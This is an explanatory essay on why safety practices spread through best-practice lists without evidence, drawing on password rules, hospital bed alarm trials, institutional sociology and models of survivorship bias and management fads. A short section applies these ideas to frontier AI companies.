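# Safety practices that spread without evidence: best-practice repositories in medicine, cybersecurity and AI

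## What practice repositories are and how a safety practice can fail

Hospitals, companies with computer systems to protect, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) copy many of their safety measures from one another, often through published lists of best practices. Some measures on these lists have good evidence behind them, but others spread for years before anyone checks whether they prevent harm.

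Forced password changes are a familiar case. For years many office workers had to invent a new password every few months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security rules for federal agencies, and the 2013 edition of its *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* required a maximum password lifetime at every security level but let each agency choose the number of days. NIST reversed its position in 2017, and EDUCAUSE, a university IT association, welcomed the change in *NIST Has Spoken Death to Complexity Long Live the Passphrase* (2017). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now forbid forced periodic changes but still require a change when a password shows signs of compromise.

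### Practice repositories

A practice repository is a published collection of recommended measures. The current edition of NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), gives each measure a code, a wording and some discussion, and leaves blanks for organisations to fill in to suit their own systems. Medicine has accreditation manuals. The Joint Commission, which inspects American hospitals, has long used standards that cover such things as doctors' credentials and quality-improvement projects, according to *Conceptual Framework for a New Tool* (2003). AI has databases, such as the one of 831 measures that accompanies the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, and series of guidance papers, such as the *Publications* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

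These repositories differ considerably in how binding they are. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's catalogue, and a hospital that falls short of the Joint Commission's standards can lose its accreditation. No one is required to act on an entry in the MIT database.

Publishers of repositories also borrow from one another. MIT's researchers took all 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks. NIST's 2013 catalogue left the maximum age of a password blank, but the Center for Internet Security, another publisher of security lists, filled in 60 days or fewer for some versions of Windows. *Password-Based Authentication*, a reference page from Tenable, which sells security-checking software, lists that 60-day item under NIST's rule. A measure can therefore appear on several lists without anyone ever having tested it.

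The format of an entry may not have a place for test results. In the 2013 catalogue, the entry on passwords and other credentials consists of the rule, guidance on applying it, optional additions, a priority level, and references to government memoranda, technical standards and other NIST publications.

### What makes a practice "best"

A best practice is a measure that someone recommends for general adoption. The grounds for recommending it can vary widely. The strongest is a measured effect, meaning that someone counted falls, infections or break-ins with and without the measure and found fewer with it.

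Agreement among experts is another basis for recommending a practice. *Do family physicians with focused practice or Care of the Elderly training* (2026), a study of primary care for older people, took its list of good care processes from an expert panel. The panellists reviewed a draft definition of each process in a meeting, rated the items in two questionnaires, and endorsed 12. Experts may have a great deal of experience to draw on, or hardly any data. In its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, first issued in 2004, NIST acknowledged that it had few real passwords to study. It used old experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text to estimate how hard passwords are to guess, and told readers to treat the result as no more than "a very rough rule of thumb".

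Common use is the weakest ground for recommending a practice. When most hospitals have bed alarms that go off when a patient gets up, a hospital without them starts to look careless, whether or not the alarms help patients. Common use can also make it harder to test whether the alarms work. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* (2017) raises the concern that richer countries may no longer be able to run a trial of alarms against no alarms, because the devices are already so widely used.

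Readers of a repository often cannot tell which of these grounds an entry rests on. *Improved quality of physiotherapy care in patients with Whiplash-Associated Disorders* (2022) adopts a definition of a healthcare quality indicator as an element of practice for which there is "evidence or consensus" that it can be used to assess quality. An indicator can therefore meet this definition through consensus alone.

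### Three questions to ask of any practice

Whatever the grounds for recommending it, a safety practice has to get through three stages before it protects anyone:

1. Do people carry it out?
2. Does it change the thing it acts on?
3. Does harm fall as a result?

Bed alarms show that staff can adopt a safety practice without making patients safer. A pressure pad on the bed triggers a sound or a nurse's pager when the patient gets up, so that a nurse can come in time to prevent a fall. Ronald Shorr and colleagues tested the idea over 18 months on 16 nursing units of an urban hospital, with 27,672 patients. Half of the units received training and technical support to promote the alarms. The other half had alarms available but got no encouragement to use them. HFM Magazine's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls* reported that staff on the encouraged units used alarms almost 36 times as much,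 but neither falls nor injuries from falls went down.

Shorr's explanation is that nurses often ignored the alarms because so many were false, and that by the time an alarm sounded the patient might already have fallen. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites observational research in which 52 per cent of activations were false and a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond, much longer than it can take a patient to get up and fall.

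A manager who counted only the alarms in use on Shorr's units would have seen a great success. An intermediate measure like this is easier to observe than harm, and people take it as a sign of safety. Other examples are the share of completed checklists and an AI model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). Organisations have a decent reason to rely on such measures, since harm is often rare. There may be only one or two falls per hospital bed each year, so a short study on one ward would record very few.

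An intermediate measure can also appear at the second stage. NIST requires websites to let people use password managers, citing research that people who use them tend to choose stronger passwords. This is better evidence than a count of how many people have installed a password manager, but someone still has to show that accounts with stronger passwords suffer fewer break-ins.

In 1966, Avedis Donabedian divided the quality of care into structure (staff, training and equipment), process (what staff do to and for the patient) and outcome (how the patient ends up). *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* (2011) explains that good structures should promote good processes, which should in turn lead to better outcomes. A safety practice can fail at either step. An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital has a falls committee and alarms, but *Conceptual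 Framework for a New Tool* notes that evidence for structural criteria has often been lacking.

### How to tell whether harm fell

A randomised trial assigns the measure to some patients, wards or companies at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in harm between them probably comes from the measure.

A before-and-after study compares the same place before and after it adopts a measure. It is cheap, and an organisation can do it alone, but it cannot separate the measure's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in between.

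That mistake is a case of confounding, in which another factor affects the amount of harm and also differs between the groups or periods being compared. Suppose a ward buys alarms in January and has fewer falls by June. If it also hired two night nurses in March, nobody can tell from those figures alone whether the alarms, the nurses or both reduced the falls.

Randomisation deals with most of this, though people can still change their behaviour during a trial in ways that affect the results. Pu and colleagues tested alarms by taking them away. On wards that were trying to eliminate alarms, patients were less likely to have their call bell, table and phone within reach. On wards that were only reducing their use, staff more often placed patients where someone outside the room could see them. Any of these differences might itself affect falls.

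### Untested, ineffective and harmful practices

An untested practice is one whose effect on harm nobody has measured, so it may work very well. An ineffective practice has had an adequate test and did not reduce the harm it was meant to reduce. A harmful practice makes things worse, either by increasing the original harm or by creating a new one.

Rules that demand capitals, digits and symbols in a password show how the last of these can happen. People satisfy such rules in predictable ways, which attackers know. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of a user who changes "password" to "Password1!". NIST adds that very complex passwords create another weakness, because people are more likely to write them down or store them unsafely. NIST does not measure how many break-ins result, so this route to harm is plausible but not demonstrated.

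People often confuse untested practices with ineffective ones, usually by saying "there is no evidence that it works". This may mean that nobody has studied the practice, or it may mean that a study was too small to detect an effect. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a trial "negative" merely because its result was not statistically significant. Their best example is a group of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 randomised trials found a significant effect, so someone who just counted significant results would have rejected the treatment. When researchers pooled the data, they found that the treatment reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Doctors had been slow to recognise its value because most of the trials were individually too small to show it.

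The evidence on bed alarms needs the same care. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, note that no randomised trial of alarms on their own has shown a significant effect on falls. Alarms may still have an effect, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (2021) reports that a 2018 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, put the risk of falling with alarms at 0.93 times the risk without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.24. A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data. This one runs from a cut of more than half to more than a doubling, so a hospital can learn very little from it. Shorr's trial could not exclude a small benefit either.

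Burton, writing on Cochrane UK's blog, would say that a measure "does not work" only when a large body of evidence from many patients shows no detectable difference and any remaining effect would be trivially small. Someone has to decide what counts as trivial. Before a trial by Pu and colleagues, a committee of managers and clinicians from the participating hospitals agreed that alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 days of bed occupancy to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbance to patients. Then 18 wards in Melbourne, switching over at random dates across ten months, either reduced their use of alarms or tried to stop using them altogether.

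For the wards that cut down on alarms, the data narrowly ruled out an increase in falls larger than the committee's limit. For the wards that tried to stop using them, the data could not rule out an increase of up to 3.68 falls per 1,000 bed days, though patients there reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

The first of the three questions also applies to withdrawing a practice. Alarm use reached zero in only 29 of the 45 monthly ward records from the elimination group. So heavy use of alarms looks hard to justify, at least on wards like these, but abolishing them is still a risk. A practice with only inconclusive results is closer to untested than to ineffective, even after several trials.

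### Where writers on the subject disagree

Few people dispute that lists of best practices include untested measures, but there is disagreement about why. Some think organisations copy measures mainly to look responsible to regulators, customers and peers, and care less about whether the measures work. Others think organisations copy in good faith but learn from a misleading sample of other organisations' experience.

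People also disagree about whether to share a measure before anyone has proved that it works. If it does work, as streptokinase did, people go without its benefits while they wait for proof. Altman and Bland doubted that a lack of evidence always justifies inaction in public health. But sharing early risks spreading another ineffective measure, like bed alarms. Some writers also defend safety rituals, which are practices that people keep up for what they show to others or to themselves, arguing that they have uses besides any direct effect on the risk. Others object that these rituals take up staff time.

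The last disagreement is over whether anyone can reliably find and remove failed practices. NIST's reversal of its password rule is somewhat encouraging. But in September 2024, seven years after the first reversal, Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended that passwords expire.

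## The view that organisations adopt safety practices to be seen as legitimate

The idea that organisations copy safety measures to look responsible comes from institutional sociology, which studies how laws, professions and shared beliefs shape organisations. Its central concept is legitimacy, which an organisation has when regulators, customers, peers and the public accept it as proper and responsible. Institutional sociologists argue that organisations need legitimacy much as they need money, and that they can gain it by adopting measures widely considered sensible, whether or not those measures work.

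### How a measure can pay off without working

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that the rapid growth of formal structure, such as departments, programmes and written policies, needed an explanation other than coordination. Most theorists of the time assumed that organisations had these structures because they were the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who studied real organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers did not carry out their own decisions, and evaluations were too vague to control anything.

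Meyer and Rowan start with what they call rationalised myths, which are rules that treat a social purpose as a technical problem and prescribe the proper means of solving it. People take these rules for granted, whether or not anyone has checked their results. The word "myth" is a little misleading, because the rule may be sound. They allow that a myth can begin as a particularly effective practice in one industry, which people then write down as a general principle. Laws, training courses and public opinion push other organisations to adopt it, including some in quite different circumstances.

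An organisation that follows such rules gains legitimacy, and with it funding, customers and protection from blame. Meyer and Rowan give safety departments as one example. Once a society has laws and experts on workplace safety, a firm needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme to avoid looking negligent. It needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because the state might close the building without them. If a plan fails, managers can point to the economic analyses they commissioned, even if nobody read them, as evidence that they decided prudently. A security manager could use a completed checklist in the same way after a break-in.

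Large organisations also try to write the rules. Car makers, for example, try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car, which their rivals then have to meet. A company that gets its existing safety practice onto an official list would benefit similarly, because it would comply without changing anything.

These rules are general, so a standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and rules from different sources can contradict one another. But an organisation that openly refused to follow them would lose legitimacy, and admitting that its structure does not fit the work would be just as damaging. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually keep the formal structure while staff carry on as before, which is known as ceremonial compliance. Managers keep goals vague (in Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), leave the real decisions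 to professionals and avoid collecting data on results.

Inspection would threaten this arrangement, so everyone involved has a reason to keep inspection light. Meyer and Rowan say that organisations rely on confidence and good faith instead. Managers assume that the professionals are competent, and accrediting agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, since staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. They take no position on whether the overall effect is good or bad.

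They also expect some organisations to behave like this more than others. Where customers can easily judge the product, survival often depends on efficiency. A customer or a government can inspect a car much more easily than what a school has taught a graduate. Safety looks more like schooling, because a hospital with no serious accidents this year may have excellent safeguards or may have been lucky.

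Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, point out an ambiguity in Meyer and Rowan's article. In one part, people sincerely regard the structure as effective and necessary, but in another, the structure is a front that has little to do with what anyone does. Tolbert and Zucker object that a belief people take for granted ought to affect their behaviour, and that a structure nobody acts on hardly deserves to be called an institution. The difference matters for safety because a manager who sincerely believes in bed alarms might give them up after reading a good trial, while one who keeps them to satisfy the inspector will give them up only when the inspector stops asking for them.

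### Three pressures that make organisations alike

Meyer and Rowan explain why a single organisation might adopt a measure for show. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), asked why whole fields of organisations converge. They noticed the paradox that "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". They call this convergence isomorphism and distinguish three processes that produce it.

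- Coercive isomorphism comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as the state or a major funder. Federal agencies follow NIST's catalogue because they have to.
- Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell what works, they copy organisations that seem successful. A hospital that buys bed alarms because the respected hospital across town has them is doing this.
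- Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who took the same courses and belong to the same associations carry the same idea of good practice from one employer to the next.

The three often overlap. A security manager may demand regular password changes because an auditor expects them, other companies require them, and they were part of the manager's training.

DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to become more alike when they depend on a few sources of support, when their goals are unclear, when they do not understand how their technology produces results, and when their staff share a professional training. They also expect convergence to depend on how structured the field is, meaning roughly how much its members deal with one another and see themselves as being in the same business.

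Forty years later, in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) summarised the theory in 75 words that make one of its limits clearer. Where competition is fierce and selects strongly for performance, organisations in the same niche become alike anyway, because those that perform badly disappear. The institutional explanation applies where that selection is weak and the field is well structured. It also requires at least one of three conditions: common regulation, success that is ambiguous or unpredictable, or an active profession.

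Many safety measures seem to fit this description. A hospital will not go bankrupt because its bed alarms do nothing.

Powell was also fairly critical of the original article. Among his criticisms was that it needed an equivalent theory of how organisations come to abandon practices, since a new practice often has to displace an old one. This is a serious gap for anyone who publishes a list of best practices, because the theory explains much more about how measures get onto the list than about how to remove them.

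### When people follow the rule and it still fails

Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that adopt policies but don't follow them. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They argue that it has become less important than means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy but the practice has little connection to the goal.

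Policy-practice decoupling is a failure at the first of the three questions from the previous section, because people do not carry out the measure. Means-ends decoupling is a failure at the second or third. Shorr's trial of bed alarms is an example of means-ends decoupling, since the nurses did use the alarms.

Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, describe a development charity where means-ends decoupling affected much of the work. Donors wanted proof that the charity spent their money effectively, so its British head office began to count how many people each project reached. The Asian office responded by repeating old projects that produced large numbers, cutting back on small experimental projects, and avoiding advocacy because the beneficiaries were hard to count. It built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that local people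 became healthier. The director for Asia told the researchers, "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure". The toilet count gave head office no reason to check whether people's health had improved. This is a single case, and their health may have improved without anyone noticing.

Means-ends decoupling matters more for practice repositories because it can persist even when organisations implement practices honestly and are audited. An auditor with a list can find out whether a company has a policy and follows it, and can make the company follow it if it does not. But if the measure is useless, the audit only ensures that everyone carries it out properly. Audits may even make the problem worse by making organisations obey a bad rule they had quietly ignored.

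Bromley and Powell expect problems when organisations monitor activities whose connection to the goal is unclear. Internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources often go to monitoring instead of the goal.

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, adds that the problem is worst in "opaque" fields, where it is hard to tell what organisations do, what causes what, and how well anyone is performing. He studies voluntary standards for sustainable production and argues that enforcing them strictly can make their goals harder to achieve. For example, a farm that has to follow a detailed rule exactly cannot adapt it to local conditions.

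Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, think the term "means-ends decoupling" is a mistake. They argue that an organisation that follows a policy and misses the goal has chosen ineffective means, which is a technical problem of costs, design and performance and has little to do with how audiences grant legitimacy. They may well be right about the theory. Their objection is useful for a repository because it separates two problems that need different remedies. Closer inspection can deal with a policy that nobody follows, but a policy that everyone follows to no effect needs to be tested.

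They also argue that policy-practice decoupling may be temporary. Critics can hold a company to a public promise it made for the sake of its image, and over time its practice may catch up. An empty commitment can therefore still have some value, but if the measure is untested, putting it into practice doesn't show that it works.

Ramoglou and colleagues argue, more oddly, that policymakers often do not want organisations to take a rule very seriously. The policymakers promote it for appearances and expect everyone to understand this without being told. On this account, the charity was mistaken to think that head office meant the rule seriously. If the rule is useless, ceremonial compliance protects the work from it. Ramoglou and colleagues would like policymakers to be more open about which rules they want followed. Including rules for appearances seems a poor way to run a safety list, because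 a reader who suspects that some entries are for show cannot tell which, and may skip one that prevents deaths.

### When courts accept the structure as proof

Being seen as legitimate can help an organisation in court. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how this happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices, often on the advice of personnel managers and lawyers. As these became common, judges began to treat them as a sign that an employer was acting fairly.

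Edelman and four colleagues tested this in 2011 with a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers over those years, inferring fair treatment from the mere presence of a policy or procedure without asking whether it worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court established a form of this deference in law when it ruled that, in some sexual harassment cases, an employer could defend itself partly by showing that it had a complaints procedure which the employee had unreasonably failed to use.

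Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Her study shows that the judges did not closely examine whether the employers' procedures prevented discrimination. It does not show that the employers in these cases discriminated. The same mechanism could easily apply to safety. If enough companies adopt a measure, a court may decide that a careful company would have it. A company that then drops the measure because a trial found no benefit takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by keeping it.

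### Evidence from cities, hospitals and employers

The best-known test of the theory concerns American city governments. In the late nineteenth century politicians commonly gave city jobs to their supporters. Civil service reform replaced this with hiring and promotion on merit. In a study published in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker examined how the reform spread between 1880 and 1935. Cities adopted it quickly where the state required it and gradually elsewhere. Among cities free to choose, a city's characteristics helped to predict adoption until about 1915, as one would expect if cities were solving problems of their own. After that, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the late cities adopted the reform because it had come to be seen as part of a proper city government.

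This is an inference from what the data failed to predict, and other explanations could fit the same pattern. If the cities that most needed reform adopted it early, the remaining ones would differ less in their need, and any link between need and adoption would be harder to detect. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, which uses a sample of 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, finds instead that features of cities and states largely determined when and where reform happened. These included a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents, how long its politicians served, and whether the state had its own merit system. A state merit system could well be a source of coercive pressure, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other, but the second suggests that legitimacy explains less of the spread of reform.

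A reform may also be adopted because some group wanted it. *Civil service adoption in America* points to city employees, who gained new protections from the reform. Safety practices also have groups that benefit from them, such as the firms that sell bed alarms and the consultants who write policies.

Civil service reform appears to have changed how cities spent their money, though some of the late adopters may have introduced it to look modern. *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth* compared cities while controlling for fixed differences between them and for changes over time that affected them all. Cities that adopted civil service went on to spend a larger share of their budgets on roads and sewers. The study's premise was that permanent officials can wait longer than political appointees for an investment to produce benefits.

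*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study total quality management (TQM), a method in which staff continually measure and improve their own work processes. Early adopters tailored TQM to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters adopted the standard form and gained legitimacy. This is stronger evidence than the study of cities because the researchers examined which form of TQM each hospital adopted and how the hospital benefited, as well as when it adopted TQM.

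Even so, the division between early adopters who seek efficiency and late adopters who conform is probably too simple, since a hospital director can want both better care and a better reputation. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also studied TQM in American hospitals, and argue that economic and social considerations interact in the decisions of both early and late adopters.

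None of these studies counted harm. The closest thing to a direct test of popular best practices comes from a different field, workplace diversity. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal data on the staff of 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey asking employers which diversity measures they had introduced and when. They checked whether the share of white women, black women and black men in management rose afterwards.

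Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews had the least effect. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when an employer made someone responsible for the result, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or dedicated staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in companies that had made someone responsible.

The employers chose their own measures, so those that appointed a committee may also have been more determined to change in other ways. With that caution, the result doesn't fully support either side. Employers had adopted measures that did little for the goal, as the institutional sociologists would expect. But the measure that did best was a new committee or office, the sort of structure Meyer and Rowan suspected of being ceremonial, so nobody could have identified the ineffective practices by their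 appearance.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Late adoption is consistent with both the legitimacy view and ordinary learning. A hospital that waits ten years can read about what happened to the hospitals that went first. Tolbert and Zucker make this point themselves in their later paper. Inventing a new structure and adopting an unsuitable one are both expensive, so an efficient organisation watches others like itself before deciding. A late adopter may therefore have a good reason to adopt even if it has no special problem of its own.

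Similarity proves even less. Surgeons everywhere sterilise their instruments, and they would do so even if nobody were watching.

The most informative evidence would probably be how organisations respond when a good study finds that a popular measure does not work. If they adopted it because they thought it worked, adoption should slow down and some of them should drop it. If they adopted it for legitimacy, the study should make little difference until an inspector, insurer or court changes its expectations. Researchers would need to know when the study came out and when the expectations changed, and the two dates should not be too close together. NIST's reversal on passwords is less helpful here than it looks, because the same document contained both the new advice and the new official expectation. The professionals Hickford had worked with who still believed in the old rule may have been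 attached to it, or they may not have heard about the change.

Another test is whether organisations prefer measures that outsiders can see, as they should if they care about legitimacy. If a published policy and an unpublicised internal check cost the same and have equally good evidence behind them, organisations that learn from evidence should adopt both at about the same rate, while those seeking legitimacy should favour the policy.

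It would also help to know whether organisations want to see their own results. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations that depend on ceremony will try to minimise evaluation. An organisation that sincerely wants to learn should welcome evaluation, or at least not obstruct it. Meyer and Rowan also suggest experiments, such as giving managers hypothetical planning decisions that differ only in how established a profession or programme is. Researchers could do the same with safety measures, varying the endorsements and the trial results separately.

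These tests concern an organisation's motives for adopting a practice, which do not determine whether the practice works. An organisation may adopt a useful practice only to please a regulator. Another may sincerely try to learn from others but choose badly, for instance because it hears mainly from organisations that survived.

### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI companies?

AI companies fit some of DiMaggio and Powell's conditions better than others. Even a perfect fit would not show that their safety practices are useless, because the conditions predict only how similar organisations will become.

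AI products as a whole don't meet the condition of weak selection for performance, because the companies compete hard and customers can quickly find out which model writes better code. Customers are much less able to judge whether a safety measure has made a rare disaster less likely. So the condition plausibly holds for measures against severe harms, and less plausibly for measures against everyday failures that users notice and complain about.

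The field is well structured. It has few leading companies, they follow one another's work closely, and several belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

Only some AI companies depend on a few patrons. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on a handful of large technology firms for investment and computing power, whereas Google can fund its AI work from its other businesses. Dependence on patrons leads to similar safety practices only if the patrons ask for them, and investors may care more about revenue. Governments are a clearer source of coercive pressure. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. The law leaves much of the content to the companies, so they could publish similar frameworks while following different practices.

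The most important safety goals are unclear. Companies can agree that they want "safe" AI without agreeing on which risks come first or how much risk is acceptable. Narrower goals can be quite precise, such as cutting the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and a company can check its progress on those without looking at what its competitors do.

Uncertain technology is one of the conditions under which DiMaggio and Powell expect managers to copy their peers, and the one that AI companies meet most fully. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do or how it will behave in situations they did not test.

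AI companies partly share a professional training. Many of their researchers studied machine learning in similar university departments, and they often move between companies and take their habits with them. But AI safety has no licensing exam or agreed curriculum, so companies can't screen safety staff by licence, as hospitals can with doctors, and can put almost anyone in charge of safety.

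## The view that organisations copy in good faith but learn from a biased sample

Managers who study other organisations only to prevent accidents, and not to improve their own organisation's image, may still copy useless safety measures, because the organisations they can see are a misleading sample.

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates how firms adopt digital technology and distinguishes two kinds of copying. Some firms copy whatever is common among their peers, whether or not it works, which fits the legitimacy view. Others copy visibly successful peers because they infer that the practice caused the success. The good-faith view mainly concerns how that inference goes wrong.

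### What the survivors leave out

Jerker Denrell, who studies organisational behaviour, set out the argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Many organisations fail and disappear, so anyone who looks for lessons sees mostly survivors. Books and the business press make this worse by concentrating on successful companies. Denrell calls this undersampling of failure.

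Suppose 100 companies play safe and each earn $5 million a year. Another 100 each stake everything on a single product. Half of those earn $15 million, and the other half lose $5 million and close. Both groups average $5 million. But a consultant who arrives after the closures will find 100 cautious companies earning $5 million and 50 gamblers earning $15 million, and will probably recommend gambling.

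A useless practice that carries no risk can get onto a list more simply. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, according to Krakovsky's (2004) article for Stanford's business school. If 80 per cent of all hospitals have a falls committee and the committees do nothing, about 80 per cent of the hospitals with good records will have one, and so will about 80 per cent of those with bad records. Someone who looks only at the hospitals with good records may take the first figure as evidence that the committees work. When Denrell asked some "best practices" experts whether they had compared successes with failures, they said they had not looked at failures because they were interested in success.

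Undersampling can also keep good precautions off a list. A precaution against a rare disaster costs money every year but is needed only rarely. If the organisations that skipped it and had the disaster have closed, the survivors that skipped it will look better run than the organisations that paid for it. Organisations can also learn from a biased sample of their own experience because, as Denrell points out, people avoid options that turned out badly before. A hospital that tries a good measure in an unlucky month may drop it and never find out that it was good.

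Complete records would not entirely remove this bias, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, gives the example of Dell, which *Fortune* ranked first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, with performance slumping, Michael Dell removed the chief executive, and *Business Week* said the company had succumbed to complacency. Similarly, after an accident, an investigator could describe a hospital's culture as lax when it had previously seemed relaxed and trusting.

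Copying only long-lived organisations can still mean learning from a biased sample. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Half of the firms had high skill and half low, and in each period the worst-performing 10 per cent closed and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck was lasting and occasionally enormous, the share rose at first but then fell back almost to half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because surviving that long required an extreme result, and extreme results came mostly from luck.

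The effect disappeared when each firm's luck changed independently from period to period, so it matters whether luck persists. A hospital that serves unusually healthy patients may have a good record for decades whatever its staff do.

### Copying the winners when the winners are lucky

Strang and Macy (2001), in *In search of excellence*, asked how fads spread among businesses. In their computer model, a firm that believes it is failing imitates its most successful peers. This imitation was enough to produce waves of adoption in the model, even when the innovation was worthless.

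A version much simpler than theirs shows why. Take 100 firms whose yearly results are pure luck, and give ten of them a practice that does nothing. Each year:

1. Every firm observes its own result and what the best-performing firm does.
2. A firm in the bottom half that lacks the practice adopts it if the best firm has it.
3. A firm in the bottom half that has the practice abandons it if the best firm lacks it.
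4. Firms in the top half change nothing.

There is a one in ten chance that the best firm has the practice. If it does, about 45 disappointed firms adopt the practice, and the number of users rises from 10 to about 55. The next year's best firm is more likely than not to be a user, simply because most firms now are, so the practice may well spread further. Eventually a firm without it comes top, and about half of the users drop it.

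On average the practice gains no users, because in the other nine cases out of ten the number falls to about five. But few people will hear about the practices that lost users. If 50 useless practices start like this, about five should spread widely in the first year. Someone who compiled a list of best practices at the end of that year would find each of those five in more than half of the industry, including at its top performer.

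Strang and Macy found that fads were most robust when the innovation helped a little. A likely reason is that firms using a slightly useful practice are more often among the top performers, but still have the bad years that make firms give it up.

In *Coevolution in management fashion*, Strang, David and Akhlaghpour (2014) modelled consultants, like organisations, as copying their most successful peers rather than inventing fashions to sell. Fads still appeared in the model. Low-quality consultants took up a popular practice and undermined it, and better consultants left for less crowded niches, which started the next fashion.

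People who copy whatever is common can also go wrong without caring about legitimacy, since other people's choices may contain information. Bendor, Huberman and Wu (2018), in *Management Fads, Pedagogies, and other Soft Technologies*, have organisations choose one after another between options A and B according to this rule:

chance of choosing A = α × p + (1 − α) × (share of earlier adopters who chose A)

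Here p is the chance that someone judging alone would pick A, and α is the weight that people put on their own judgement. If α is zero and each option starts with one supporter, every possible split is equally likely. After 1,000 choices, A is as likely to have almost everyone as to have half. A's share varies widely at first and then settles, because each new choice changes it less. People in the industry could easily mistake the stable share for evidence of which option is better.

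If people give their own judgement any weight, the share eventually moves towards p, though very slowly when that weight, α, is small. This is only partly reassuring, because when the two options are equally good, p is about a half, and about half of the organisations end up with a practice that makes no difference.

Bendor and colleagues' main example is quality circles, groups of employees who meet to solve problems in their own work. Perhaps 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies had adopted them by 1985, and more than 80 per cent of the adopters had given them up by 1987, with little hard evidence for or against them. The model can explain the rise but not the collapse, because every choice in it is final.

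*In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) compared the Strang and Macy model with reports from managers on benchmarking teams, which study other companies' practices. The managers said they started from a problem, concentrated on performance and relied heavily on success stories, much as the model assumes. But they also paid close attention to prestigious firms. The reports are probably somewhat biased towards the good-faith view, since a manager who copied for appearances would be unlikely to admit it.

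Still and Strang (2009), in *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?*, studied one bank's benchmarking programme. The bank disproportionately chose to visit prestigious firms and firms connected to it through executives who had changed jobs, and these firms then strongly influenced it. The bank may have been seeking respectability or may have sincerely believed that famous firms know best, but in either case it was learning from a narrow sample.

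The sample narrows further when the same firm remains the leader. In *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, Fang and Denrell (2021) used a simple model to show that firms which copy the leader then see mostly that one firm's practices, whereas they see a variety if the leader keeps changing.

The problem is worse for rare accidents, because nearly every organisation has a perfect record and none stands out as the safest to copy. Managers may then copy the safety measures of whichever organisation leads in something else, such as revenue.

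### Why a clean accident record is weak evidence

Denrell advises comparing failures with successes, which requires enough failures to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twelve AI labs has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year, and that all twelve adopt a practice that has no effect. The chance that no lab has an accident in the next two years (24 lab-years) is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent, so the useless practice will probably have a perfect record.

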